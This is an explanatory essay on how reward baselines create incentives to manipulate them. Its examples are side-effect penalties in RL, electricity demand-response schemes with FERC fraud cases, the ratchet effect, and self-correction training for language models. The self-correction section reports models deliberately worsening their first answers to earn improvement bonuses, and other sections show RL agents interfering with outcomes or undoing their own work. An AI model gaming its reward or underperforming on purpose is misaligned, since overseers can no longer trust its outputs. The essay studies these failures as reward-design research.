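Machine learning researchers also use the word "baseline" for a number that a training algorithm subtracts from the reward. This gives the agent nothing to manipulate. In policy-gradient training, the current policy tries out actions, and the algorithm makes actions with higher rewards more likely. A basic update is R × ∇log π(a), where R is the reward, π(a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Subtracting a constant b from R makes the updates less noisy and leaves their average unchanged, since the subtracted part averages to

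Σ π(a) × b × ∇log π(a) = b × Σ ∇π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0.

The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to 1. For example, a policy might choose between two packing methods with equal probability, earning 10 from the first and 12 from the second. If the only parameter is the log-odds of the second method, ∇log π is −0.5 for the first method and +0.5 for the second. Without a baseline, the updates are −5 and +6, which average 0.5. With a baseline of b = 11, both updates are exactly 0.5.

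The baseline must not depend on the action. If the algorithm subtracted 10 from the first reward and 12 from the second, both updates would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. The result also requires that the data come from the current policy, as *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) explains. With data from a different policy, the choice of b can change what the system learns. In the method of *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), for example, a positive baseline makes the policy more deterministic. Even so, b is part of the learning rule, not the score. The agent's objective is still R, and a lower b does not increase its reward.

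### Penalties for side effects

A penalty for side effects is a harder case. A designer who wants a robot to carry a box across a room cannot list everything it should leave unbroken on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead subtract a general penalty for changing the world. At each step the agent receives

r − β × d(s; s′),

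where r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the action, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this baseline is a reference point for measuring impact and not a standard for judging performance. Since it enters the agent's reward all the same, the path criterion applies. The agent now does best by staying close to the baseline, whereas a growth target rewards it for getting far above.

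For d, Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states, compared with the baseline. Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, and breaking a hundred vases puts many more states out of reach. A simpler measure is the difficulty of returning to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so one broken vase counts as much as a hundred.

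The obvious baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square, which it can do just as fast without touching the dish. On a scale where 1 is the best possible performance, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. An agent with a relative reachability penalty measured against the starting state took the sushi off the belt and scored 0. States that contain the sushi become unreachable once the customer eats it, so the agent avoided the penalty by preventing the meal. Stopping changes that the agent did not cause is called *interference*.

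A baseline can lead to bad behavior even when the agent cannot influence it. Here, the baseline was the starting state, which the agent's decisions could not affect. The agent still behaved badly because it could change the present state to match an outdated baseline.

The *inaction* baseline replaces the starting state with the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so there is nothing to prevent, and the agents in the experiment performed almost perfectly. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) later formally defined interference in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* as a case where some policy earns more than the default policy (doing nothing, for example) when the task reward is zero. They also tested a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable. The agent interfered with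 the sushi once per episode when the bonus covered every future task, and never when it covered only tasks that would have remained achievable by default. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 and 0.05 times per episode, respectively.

The inaction baseline creates a different problem, which the 2018 experiments showed with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Because the vase would break if the agent did nothing, an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the penalty continues for as long as the vase stays intact. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*, where the agent undoes its own effects to return to the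 baseline. It didn't occur when the measure ignored reversible changes, because taking the vase off the belt then incurred no penalty.

The *stepwise inaction* baseline removes the reason to put the vase back. It compares the present state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. It makes this comparison once for each action, and after the rescue the default is that the vase stays safely off the belt. All the agents with this baseline did well in both environments.

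### A baseline that moves with the agent

The stepwise baseline is reset at each step to start from the current state, so it depends on the agent's earlier actions. This matters when an action causes harm only later. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Designers therefore add inaction rollouts, which compare two simulations. In the first, the agent takes the action and then does nothing further. In the second, it does nothing from the current step onward. The vase breaks only in the first simulation, so the agent is penalized for dropping it.

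Rollouts do not help if the task requires a step that sets up harm. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent has to leave the house to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Suppose the penalty for a broken vase is 10 points. The agent loses 10 points when it opens the door, because the vase would break if the agent did nothing afterwards. Once the agent is outside, a broken vase is the default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Closing the door would save the vase but would not recover the 10 points, so the agent walks off and the vase breaks.

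*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), the forum post in which Krakovna set out the problem, gives a version with a car. After the agent accelerates, doing nothing means running a red light and hitting a pedestrian. The agent has already incurred the penalty for that outcome, and braking would probably count as a new deviation from the baseline.

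Opening the door changes the state, which changes the next baseline and therefore the penalty. The stepwise baseline is in effect a lagging baseline recomputed at every step. The agent in the example does not open the door in order to move the baseline, but another agent could act for that reason. By contrast, *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* notes that the state that would have followed from inaction since the start does not depend on what the agent does.

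The table compares the three baselines. The sushi and vase columns show results from the 2018 experiments with discounted relative reachability, which also penalizes reversible changes. The door column follows from the argument about the wind.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Door | Can the agent's earlier steps move it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish away | Saves the vase | Closes it | No |
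| Inaction since the start | Leaves the dish | Saves the vase, then puts it back | Closes it | No |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish | Saves the vase | Leaves it open | Yes |

### Is offsetting always bad?

Closing the door is also offsetting, since the agent undoes its own earlier action. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues treated offsetting as a fault to eliminate, but by 2020 they argued that whether it is desirable depends on the purpose of the task. The agent should close the door because opening it was only a means of getting to the store, but it should not break the vase, because keeping the vase whole was the reason for taking it off the belt. The stepwise baseline discourages both kinds of offsetting, and the inaction baseline encourages both.

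Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended using inaction since the start as the baseline, together with a task reward for every state in which the task remains done. In the vase example, the agent would earn 1 point for each step at which the vase is intact. It would lose future points by putting the vase back, so it leaves the vase alone as long as putting it back would save a penalty of less than 1 per step. The researchers think requiring such a reward is fair to designers, who cannot foresee everything an agent should avoid but must specify what it should achieve.

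Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raised three objections:

- A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to make it ignore harm in the states that earn the reward.
- Many tasks have no moment of completion and earn reward bit by bit.
- An agent that continues to earn points after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

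They concluded that offsetting was still unsolved. The second objection applies most strongly to relative targets, because a warehouse never finishes shipping. Choosing the right weights partly answers the first, but a designer who could set them correctly for every kind of harm would have little need for a general penalty.

As a fallback for tasks with occasional rewards, Krakovna's post suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns one. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt, so the vase is safe in the new baseline. But it earns nothing for opening the door, so the door stays closed in the baseline and the agent still has a reason to close it. However, the agent's own successes now determine when the baseline restarts, and harm already set in motion by then could become part of the new baseline. The post therefore recommends rollouts at each restart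 and at the end of the task.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, distinguish acceptable from harmful offsetting by time instead of purpose. Undoing a temporary change soon afterwards is often what people want, as with the door. Reversing a change made long ago can cause severe harm, because others may have made decisions that rely on it. They consider a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and compares the plan with inaction over the same window. This confines offsetting to the window but misses any harm that appears later.

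The stepwise baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because this baseline does not penalize inaction or penalize the effects of a single action several times.

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is a sensible default, but on a winding road, a driver who stops acting at almost any moment will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent with the stepwise baseline could spill coffee in the car without penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Starting the comparison earlier does not always help because, as Lindner and colleagues observe, an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving. Lindner and colleagues also describe the opposite problem in environments where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. Almost anything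 the agent does there takes the world far from the baseline, so it either does nothing or has a penalty too weak to prevent real harm.

In the comments on Krakovna's post, one reader asked whether a baseline should reflect a judgement about which defaults are good. Krakovna replied that the baseline describes what happens by default, so that the agent is not penalized for events it did not cause. Another commenter suggested training a simple policy to represent normal conduct, which for the car might mean staying on the road. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as normal, and the 2020 paper left that question to future work.

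## Baselines taken from the agent's own past

When an agent's earlier results set its baseline, each action affects both its current reward and the rewards it can earn later. An agent that looks ahead weighs these effects against each other. In simple cases, we can calculate the best balance and see how strong the incentive to manipulate is and when it disappears.

### An electricity customer with a battery

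Electricity grids come under strain on a few days a year, often in hot weather, and many utilities pay customers to use less at those times. The utility announces an event and pays each participant for how far their use during the event falls below their baseline, which is often their average use on recent days without an event. A higher baseline therefore means a larger payment. In *Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines With Uncertain Event Schedules*, Ellman and Xiao (2021) worked out the best strategy for customers who know how likely events are but not when they will come.

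Each day, the customer has a default load l, the electricity they would normally use during the measured hours, and chooses a deviation a from it at a cost c(a). The state, meaning everything the customer needs to know about the past, consists of the loads on the last N ordinary days and whether today is an event day. An ordinary day adds its load to the list and pushes out the oldest one. An event day leaves the list unchanged. On event days, the utility pays a rebate of

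r × (B − (l + a)),

where r is the rate per kilowatt-hour (kWh) and B is the average of the N loads on the list. If the load exceeds the baseline, the rebate is negative and the customer pays a penalty.

The customer wants the highest expected total of rebates minus costs over the season. Ellman and Xiao's Proposition 1 gives the optimal policy:

- on an event day, choose the a that maximizes −r × a − c(a)
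- on an ordinary day, choose the a that maximizes (M × r/N) × a − c(a)

Here M is the expected number of future events whose baseline will include today's load. The rule for event days has no term for future events because the load on those days never enters a baseline. On an ordinary day, one extra kWh raises the baseline of each event it affects by 1/N kWh, which is worth r/N, so the expected gain is rM/N. Because the rebate is linear, this gain doesn't depend on what the customer does on other days, so they can choose each day's load separately.

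M has a simple form if every day is an event with the same probability p and the season still has a long way to run. Today's load stays on the list until N more ordinary days have passed. Before each of those ordinary days there may be a run of events. The run contains at least one event with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on, so its average length is p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p). With N such runs, M = N × p/(1 − p), and therefore

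M/N = p/(1 − p).

The length of the window cancels out. Averaging over more days gives each day less weight, but each day then counts towards more events.

Ellman and Xiao took their numbers from a scheme run by Consolidated Edison, New York City's utility. It pays $3 per kWh and tells customers to expect about three events in a season of roughly 150 days, so p is 0.02. An extra kWh on an ordinary day is then worth 3 × 0.02/0.98, or about 6 cents. A customer with a battery can move a kWh of use into the measured hours for 2 cents, the value of the electricity lost in charging, while running extra appliances costs 20 cents per kWh. The best policy is therefore to use the battery on ordinary days but not run extra appliances, which would be worthwhile only if p were above 1/16, or about nine events a season.

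The incentive fades towards the end of the season because fewer events remain, though with a five-day average the battery is still worth using two days before the end. The incentive grows when the customer can see events coming. If each of the next two days has a 50% chance of an event, an extra kWh today will affect one event on average. In a five-day average, that is worth $3/5, or 60 cents, which is three times the cost of running appliances.

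### What manipulation costs the utility

Ellman and Xiao then simulated customers in a scheme like Consolidated Edison's. Its baseline is the average of the five highest loads among the last ten ordinary days, and its rebates to individual customers can't fall below zero. Neither feature fits the assumptions of Proposition 1, so they computed the best policy numerically, working backwards from the last day of the season. During events, customers could save one kWh with the battery for 2 cents and another by switching off appliances, at a cost of $2 in inconvenience. An earlier version of the work, Ellman and Xiao's *Customer Incentives for Gaming Demand Response Baselines*, gives these season totals:

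| | Customer cannot raise load | Customer can raise load |
|---|---|---|
| True reduction during events | 6.0 kWh | 6.0 kWh |
| Reduction measured from the baseline | 6.0 kWh | 9.0 kWh |
| Payments from the utility | $18.0 | $27.0 |
| Customer's costs | $6.1 | $7.6 |
| Customer's net benefit | $11.9 | $19.4 |
| Utility's cost per kWh truly saved | $3.0 | $4.5 |

Being able to raise the baseline increased the customer's net benefit by 63% and the utility's cost per unit of true reduction by 50%. The customer saved as much during events as before, but the utility paid an extra $9 for 3 kWh that were not saved. To create those false savings, the customer spent about $1.50 more, or 2 cents a day for raising the load on about 75 ordinary days.

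That is half the season, because the baseline counts only the five highest of ten days. With a plain five-day average, the customer's costs came to $9.0, which implies using the battery nearly every day to get the same 9 kWh of measured reduction. Counting only the highest days puts less extra load on the grid in this case, but it also makes each unit of manipulation cheaper. When Ellman and Xiao estimated event probabilities from New York temperatures, averaging over the whole window inflated the baseline less than averaging over the highest half.

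Shorter windows generally led to more inflation in that test. Customers who can predict hot days can concentrate their extra load just before them, and those few days make up more of the baseline when the window is short. If the probability were constant, the window's length would make no difference. In a simulation with two consecutive high-risk days, customers also ran appliances beforehand, and the utility's cost per kWh actually saved was 70% higher than without manipulation.

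In simulations by Ellman and Xiao, whether the utility should charge a penalty when load exceeds the baseline depended on the battery. The simulated customers' ordinary load varied from day to day by more than they could control. Without a penalty, such a customer earns nothing on an event day when their load is far above the baseline, whatever they do, so both saving and manipulation become less attractive. For a battery that cost 2 cents per kWh, the utility paid $5.2 per kWh truly saved without penalties and $4.4 with them. For a less efficient battery that cost 5 cents per kWh, it paid $3.0 without penalties and $4.4 with them. Customers with the less efficient battery stopped manipulating the baseline when there were no penalties, because an extra kWh paid off in too few events to be worth 5 cents. But their true reduction was also smaller, at 2.9 kWh without penalties compared with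 6.0 kWh with them.

These customers knew the true probability of an event, but real customers do not. To test how much this matters, Ellman and Xiao gave a simulated customer faulty weather forecasts. With temperature errors of around 5 degrees, the customer's policy still achieved 90% of the performance of one based on the true probabilities. Even a customer who assumed the same probability every day gained significantly from manipulation. The simulations show only what customers could gain, but a randomized trial and legal settlements suggest that some real customers do inflate their baselines. A household does not have to think of the strategy itself, because software that controls a battery to minimize the bill could arrive at the same policy.

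### When every period counts twice

The electricity scheme calculates baselines only from days that don't earn money, so saving during an event doesn't lower the customer's later baselines. In most workplaces, March's output earns March's bonus and also raises April's target. This produces the ratchet effect, in which agents hold back effort to keep later targets from rising.

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called the use of current performance in setting future targets "an almost universal feature of economic planning". He modelled an enterprise that weighs higher rewards now against harder targets later. The model covers many periods and uses an explicit rule to update the target.

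A simple version shows how much incentive remains. Suppose the owner pays a bonus b for each unit of output above the target and deducts b for each unit below it. After each period, the target moves by a share λ of the surplus:

new target = old target + λ × (output − old target).

With λ = 1, the new target is simply the last period's output. With λ = 0, the target never moves.

One extra unit of output earns b now and raises the next target by λ. If output then returns to its previous path, the target gradually falls back, so the increases in later periods are λ(1 − λ), λ(1 − λ)², and so on. Each increase costs the agent b times its size. If the agent discounts the future at a rate ρ per period, a loss k periods away counts for 1/(1 + ρ)ᵏ of its size, and the losses add up to

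b × [λ/(1 + ρ) + λ(1 − λ)/(1 + ρ)² + …] = b × λ/(ρ + λ).

Subtracting this from b leaves an effective bonus of

b × ρ/(ρ + λ).

With ρ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the effective bonus is 0.1/0.6, or one sixth of its face value. Suppose the warehouse agent earns one point for every order above its target and ships 100 extra orders in one period. It gains 100 points, but its later targets rise by 50, 25, 12.5 and so on. These increases add up to 100, so an agent that did not discount the future would gain nothing. At a discount rate of 10%, the later losses are worth 83.3 points today and the agent keeps 16.7.

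The fraction is the same for lasting improvements. Under a fixed target, a permanent increase of one unit earns b in every period, which is worth 11b at a 10% discount rate. If the target closes half the gap each period, the increase earns b, then b/2, then b/4, and so on, which is worth about 1.83b, or one sixth as much. An agent will therefore turn down a better packing method if learning it costs more than a sixth of what the method would be worth under a fixed target.

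The table gives the share of the bonus that remains for other values:

| Discount rate per period | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 50% | 17% | 9% |
| 50% | 83% | 50% | 33% |

Patience makes the problem worse, because a patient agent gives more weight to the harder targets ahead. Resetting targets more often also makes it worse. A discount rate of 10% a year is about 0.8% a month, so if the target closes half the gap every month, less than 2% of the bonus is left after counting the harder targets that follow.

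An agent that expects to leave soon has less reason to hold back. With the same ρ and λ, a manager in their last period keeps the full bonus, while one with one more period to go keeps 55% of it. High staff turnover can therefore weaken the ratchet effect, but it also means managers care less about anything else that happens after they leave.

In this model, the effective bonus is positive whenever ρ is positive, so the agent may make less effort than the owner wants, but it never gains by throwing away output it could have had for free. Under percentage targets, it sometimes can. Suppose the owner pays for each percentage point of growth over the previous year. Under steady growth, an extra unit this year adds as much to this year's percentage as it takes from next year's, so the agent keeps ρ/(1 + ρ) of the bonus, the same as with λ = 1. But suppose output was 100 last year and will be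 110 this year, and the agent knows that a new machine will bring it to 165 next year. One more unit this year adds 1 percentage point now and removes about 1.36 points next year. Even after discounting at 10%, the loss is 1.24 points, so the agent does better to produce less this year, even if this saves no effort.

One criticism of the model is that it takes the updating rule as given. Laffont and Tirole (1988) place Weitzman's paper among those that study the ratchet effect with "nonoptimal mechanisms", meaning that the owner does not choose the best available scheme. An owner who could commit to λ = 0 would avoid the ratchet entirely. Laffont and Tirole study owners who cannot make such commitments and who use what they learn about an agent from its results. Once a warehouse has shipped 1,200 orders a day, the owner knows it can do so and will find it hard to ignore this when setting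 the next target.

The model also leaves out other employers. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports laboratory experiments in which ratchet effects were substantial without competition in the labour market and nearly disappeared with it.

### Paying a language model to improve on its first answer

A language model can face the same kind of target within a single conversation. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) wanted models to find and fix their own mistakes. Their model answers a mathematics or programming problem, reads an instruction saying that the solution might contain an error, and answers again. The instruction is the same whether or not the first answer was right. The first answer earns a reward r₁ and the second a reward r₂, each equal to 1 if the answer is correct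 and 0 if it is not.

Training on correctness alone did not teach self-correction. The models learned to give the best first answer they could and then leave it almost unchanged. The researchers' method, SCoRe, therefore adds a bonus to the reward for the second answer:

α × (r₂ − r₁), with α = 10.

With the bonus, a second answer scores 11 points (1 + 10) if it corrects a wrong first answer, 1 if it repeats a right one, and −10 if it replaces a right one with a wrong one. The bonus is a relative target whose baseline is the model's own first answer.

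Whether this gives the model a reason to fail the first time depends on how training assigns credit. Suppose the algorithm credits the first answer with its own reward plus the second answer's reward multiplied by a discount factor γ:

r₁ + γ × [r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁)].

If the second answer is sure to be correct, a correct first answer gives a total reward of 1 + γ, and a wrong one gives γ × (1 + α). Failing on purpose earns γα − 1 more, so it is the better strategy whenever γα > 1. With α = 10, this holds for any discount factor γ above 0.1.

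Deliberately failing the first attempt can earn more reward even when success at the second isn't certain. Let the chance of a correct second answer be q₁ after a correct first answer and q₀ after a wrong one. With γ = 1 and α = 10, the expected total reward is 11q₁ − 9 after a correct first answer and 11q₀ after a wrong one. Failing therefore earns more if it lowers the chance of a correct second answer by less than 9/11, or about 82 percentage points. A model that always keeps a right answer but recovers from a deliberate error only 30% of the time would average a reward of 3.3 by failing first and 2 by answering correctly.

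SCoRe avoids the problem by crediting each answer only with its own reward, which amounts to γ = 0. The first answer then earns only r₁, so failing on purpose can only lose a point. The second answer still earns the bonus, but by then r₁ is fixed. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0% for first answers and from 41.4% to 64.4% for second answers. On a programming test, accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4% for first answers and rose from 56.7% to 64.6% for second answers.

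Kumar and colleagues also tried γ = 0.8, but with α = 1, so γα was only 0.8. That model went back to leaving its answers unchanged. The trial does not show what happens when γα exceeds 1.

### Models that spoiled their first answers

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, came closer to testing this. They trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to correct their own programs, using a reward of

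w × r₁ + (r₂ − r₁),

and credited both answers with the whole amount. (They write γ for the weight w, but it is not a discount factor in the usual sense.) With w = 0 only the improvement counts, and training often increased it by making first answers worse. With w = 1 the reward reduces to r₂, and the models did not learn to correct themselves.

They settled on w = 0.5, which makes the reward r₂ − 0.5 × r₁. A correct first answer still lowers the reward by half a point. If answers are either right or wrong, giving a wrong first answer on purpose raises the expected reward unless it lowers the chance of a correct second answer by at least 50 percentage points. Yet one model's first-answer accuracy on a set of Python problems rose from 9% to 45%.

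A likely reason is that small models rarely recover from an error. The published figures imply that the trained model's second answer was correct about 96% of the time after a correct first answer and 20% of the time after a wrong one. With a gap that wide, deliberately getting the first answer wrong would lower the model's expected reward. However, the gap exists partly because the problems the model first got wrong were harder. A model that deliberately gave a wrong answer to a problem it could solve could recover far more often, so the same reward might be less safe for a more capable model.

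Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) report this behaviour in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*. They train a model to answer a question, argue against its own answer, rule on that argument and then give a final answer. The model is rewarded for correcting a flawed first answer, so they warn that it could make its first answers worse to have something to correct. They write that this exploit "is real and has been observed in this codebase", but do not report how often it happened, in which model or under which version of the reward.

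The published weights leave little to gain from it. A correct first answer earns 1 point and a correct final answer another 1. The final answer earns 2 if the first answer and the counter-argument's answer were both wrong. A model that is sure to end up right thus gets 2 points either way, and only 1 if it fails first and the counter-argument turns out to be right. (A further 0.4 for ruling correctly on the argument is available in every case.)

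To check whether the exploit drove their results, Abbasloo and Cheng compared first-answer accuracy at matched points in training and found no drop. They call this a control rather than a result because training raised first-answer accuracy in every version, including one that rewarded only the first answer. A rising average could also hide deliberate failures on some questions if the model improved enough on others. Any such loss was probably small, since first-answer accuracy was close to that from training for accuracy alone. In one model it was 55.6% with their method and 54.1% with accuracy training, and in another it was 36.9% and 37.0%.

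Another experiment in the paper gives stronger evidence. Every model received the same first answer, written by the untrained model, and the same counter-argument from an outside system. The trained models still reached the correct final answer 6.2 to 14.1 percentage points more often than the untrained ones. Because the trained models did not write the first answer, degrading it cannot explain this gain, although the experiment does not show whether they degraded their first answers during training.

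### Foresight across both periods

In all these cases, the agent has a reason to manipulate its baseline only if its objective, while the baseline is being set, includes the later reward measured against that baseline. The table shows how much one more unit in the earlier period is worth to the agent when its objective includes that later reward and when it doesn't.

| Agent | Earlier period | Value with foresight | Value without foresight |
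|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity customer | One more kWh on an ordinary day | r × p/(1 − p), minus its cost | Minus its cost |
| Enterprise with a moving target | One more unit of output | b × ρ/(ρ + λ) | b |
| Self-correcting model, sure of its second answer | A correct first answer | 1 − γα | 1 |

Without foresight, the customer doesn't change their load, the enterprise responds to the full bonus, and the model tries to answer correctly the first time.

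Cho and colleagues' training credited the first answer with the later improvement, so it reinforced bad first answers that preceded good second ones. The models did not need to plan ahead for this to happen. SCoRe's bonus has the same form, but its algorithm does not credit the first answer with the improvement. Withholding that credit is one possible remedy, but it also keeps the model from learning from delayed benefits.

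The protection also depends on where one step ends and the next begins. SCoRe treats the two answers as separate steps. If a model instead wrote a draft and a revision in a single response, and one reward for the improvement covered the whole response, training would credit the draft as well as the revision for that improvement. Setting γ = 0 between responses would not help, because the draft and the revision would be in the same step.

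## Evidence from electricity markets, carbon credits, firms and schools

The clearest records of baseline manipulation come from schemes that pay customers to use less electricity than their baseline. Meters log each customer's hourly use, and investigators can demand emails and take sworn testimony. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets, conducts these investigations.

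### Two paper mills in Maine

From 2005, the grid operator ISO New England paid large customers to reduce demand between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on weekdays. A new customer's baseline was its average use of grid electricity over its first five business days. The operator then updated the baseline daily with the latest meter readings, except on days when it had accepted the customer's offer to cut demand. Customers could offer a reduction for as little as $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh). The market price was nearly always higher, so the operator accepted almost every offer at $50, and a customer who made one every day could keep its first baseline indefinitely.

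In Ellman and Xiao's formula, an extra kilowatt-hour on an ordinary day is worth r × p/(1 − p), which grows without limit as p, the chance of an event, approaches 1. The utility controlled p in New York, but customers in New England could push it close to 1 themselves by making an offer every day.

Rumford Paper Company's mill used about 95 megawatts (MW) and usually generated nearly all of it on site. In 2007 Richard Silkman, who managed the consultancy Competitive Energy Services, proposed that the mill turn its generator down while ISO New England measured the baseline. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against the consultancy, the mill's purchases from the grid rose from 5–10 MW to 30–45 MW shortly before 7 a.m. on each of the five baseline days and fell back at 6 p.m. The replacement power cost about $120,000, which Silkman told the mill's managers they could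 earn back within a week.

On 31 July the generator was running normally again. ISO New England counted the drop in purchases as a cut in demand and paid $36,193 for that day. Rumford received 85% of this, so four such days would cover what it had spent. The offers continued on almost every working day until early February 2008, and five days of inflated readings led to payments on roughly 130 other days. ISO New England paid $3.34 million in total, at the expense of electricity customers across the region. Rumford received $2.84 million of this and the consultancy $166,841.

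ISO New England once restored the inflated baseline without knowing how the mill had produced it. When the generator broke down in November, the consultancy asked how Rumford should take part during the outage, and ISO New England advised it to reset the baseline to July's level.

Lincoln Paper and Tissue used the same method on a smaller scale, according to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013). It turned a 4 MW generator down by 3 MW during the measured hours, at a cost of about $10,000, and later received $379,016. Its baseline was still updated with ordinary readings when Lincoln missed the deadline for offers on five days and had no offer accepted on two others. These readings lowered the baseline from 19.39 MW to 17.73 MW, removing more than half of the 3 MW. In February 2008 ISO New England raised the minimum offer from $50 to $121, which made offers fail more often and allowed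 ordinary readings to correct the baselines.

### What the mills and the consultancy answered

Lincoln and Competitive Energy Services argued that no rule defined "normal" use or told customers how to run a generator while ISO New England set their baseline. Competitive Energy Services added that Rumford's purchases varied so much from hour to hour that nobody could say what was normal. Lincoln said its generator was unreliable, so a baseline without it reflected how the mill expected to run. Both pointed out that ISO New England had the meter readings and had raised no objection.

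FERC replied that the rules required customers only to run their plants as usual, and that conduct can be fraudulent without breaking a specific rule. The timing supports FERC, because Lincoln turned its generator down just before 7 a.m. and up again just after 6 p.m. on five measured days. Doubts about the generator's reliability might explain a week-long shutdown, but not this pattern. FERC also cited testimony that Lincoln would probably have left the generator alone if it had not joined the scheme. Lincoln had confirmed with Constellation NewEnergy, the company that enrolled it, that accepted offers would freeze the baseline.

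Lincoln also raised a real question of fairness. Its generator already reduced the mill's demand on the grid all year, which Lincoln called "pre-existing" demand response. A mill that had left the same generator idle could have joined the scheme, switched it on and been paid for the same relief to the grid. FERC answered that the scheme paid for reductions and Lincoln had made none. Any target based on an agent's own past likewise rewards a change from the baseline, so an agent that did well all along gets nothing for it.

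FERC accused all the respondents of fraud, and the cases took up to eight years to settle after the first formal orders. FERC's *Order to Show Cause and Notice of Proposed Penalty* (2012) put Rumford's possible penalty at $13.25 million. A separate *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) required Silkman to pay $1.25 million personally. The last column of the table shows how far the final terms fell short of these sums.

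| Respondent | Received from the scheme | Penalty FERC proposed or assessed | Final settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumford Paper | $2.84 million | $13.25 million | 2013: $3.04 million paid, including return of the proceeds |
| Lincoln Paper | $379,016 | $5 million | 2016: FERC's full claims allowed in bankruptcy, full payment unlikely |
| Competitive Energy Services | $166,841 | $7.5 million | 2020: $708,159 penalty and return of the proceeds |
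| Richard Silkman | Not stated separately | $1.25 million | 2020: $600,000 penalty |

Bankruptcy explains the outcome for the mills. In FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), Rumford agreed to a $10 million penalty, but FERC accepted a payment only $200,000 larger than the mill's proceeds. A spokesman told the Sun Journal, a regional newspaper, that the mill still denied wrongdoing. Lincoln was already selling its assets when it settled under FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016). FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2020* lists the final terms for Silkman and his consultancy.

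Neither mill admitted or denied fraud, but both agreed that they had turned their generators down while the operator measured the baseline and then returned them to normal. Rumford also agreed that it had never reduced its consumption because of an accepted offer.

### A week of high use, six weeks of payments

Limiting the age of a baseline reduces this incentive but does not remove it. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs electricity markets in the central United States, calculates baselines from selected days within the previous 45. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024), Linde, an industrial gas company, planned its production around that window.

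Linde's air separation plant in Indiana can draw up to 330 MW. The company worked out that seven days of high load would set its baseline for both weekdays and weekends for the next 38 days. It ran the plant hard for about a week without offering any reductions, then ran it at a lower level for about six weeks and was paid for the difference between the baseline and the lower load. It had planned both levels in advance and did not change them when the grid operator, MISO, accepted its offers. One extra megawatt for seven days could therefore earn payment for a megawatt of reduction on 38 days.

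At first, Linde timed production it needed anyway. From 2020 it also ran some equipment only to use more electricity, and vented the gases it had made. This raised the baseline, but wasted power and added load to the grid. FERC's staff concluded that Linde had broken MISO's rules by not responding to accepted offers. Linde neither admitted nor denied this, but agreed to give up $48.5 million and pay a $10.5 million penalty.

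Big River Steel, an Arkansas mill, collected similar payments without changing its electricity use. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2023), the mill was paid whenever its load fell below the baseline in the ordinary course of business, such as during planned outages. From 2019 it also offered a reduction of at least 1 MW every day. MISO normally excluded days with accepted offers from the baseline, but that now left no days to use, so its method took the five days with the highest load from the whole 45-day window. The small offers were in effect a form of baseline selection, because they changed which days counted.

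The mill gave up $15.9 million and paid a $6 million penalty, again without admitting or denying a violation. But its intent is less clear than Rumford's. In 2016 MISO staff had given the mill a presentation that suggested planned outages could qualify for payment, and FERC considered this when setting the penalty. An agent may exploit a baseline because it misunderstands what the payment is for, or because somebody has told it the practice is acceptable.

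### Looking for inflation among ordinary customers

FERC can act only on cases it discovers, so its orders do not show how common inflated baselines are. In *Money for Nothing*, Chen and Kleit (2016) looked for broader signs of inflation among 71 customers in the Philadelphia area, including colleges, hospitals and commercial businesses. These customers sold reductions in electricity use to PJM, the regional grid operator, between January 2010 and August 2011. PJM set each customer's weekday baseline by taking the last five weekdays without an accepted offer and averaging the customer's use on the four highest.

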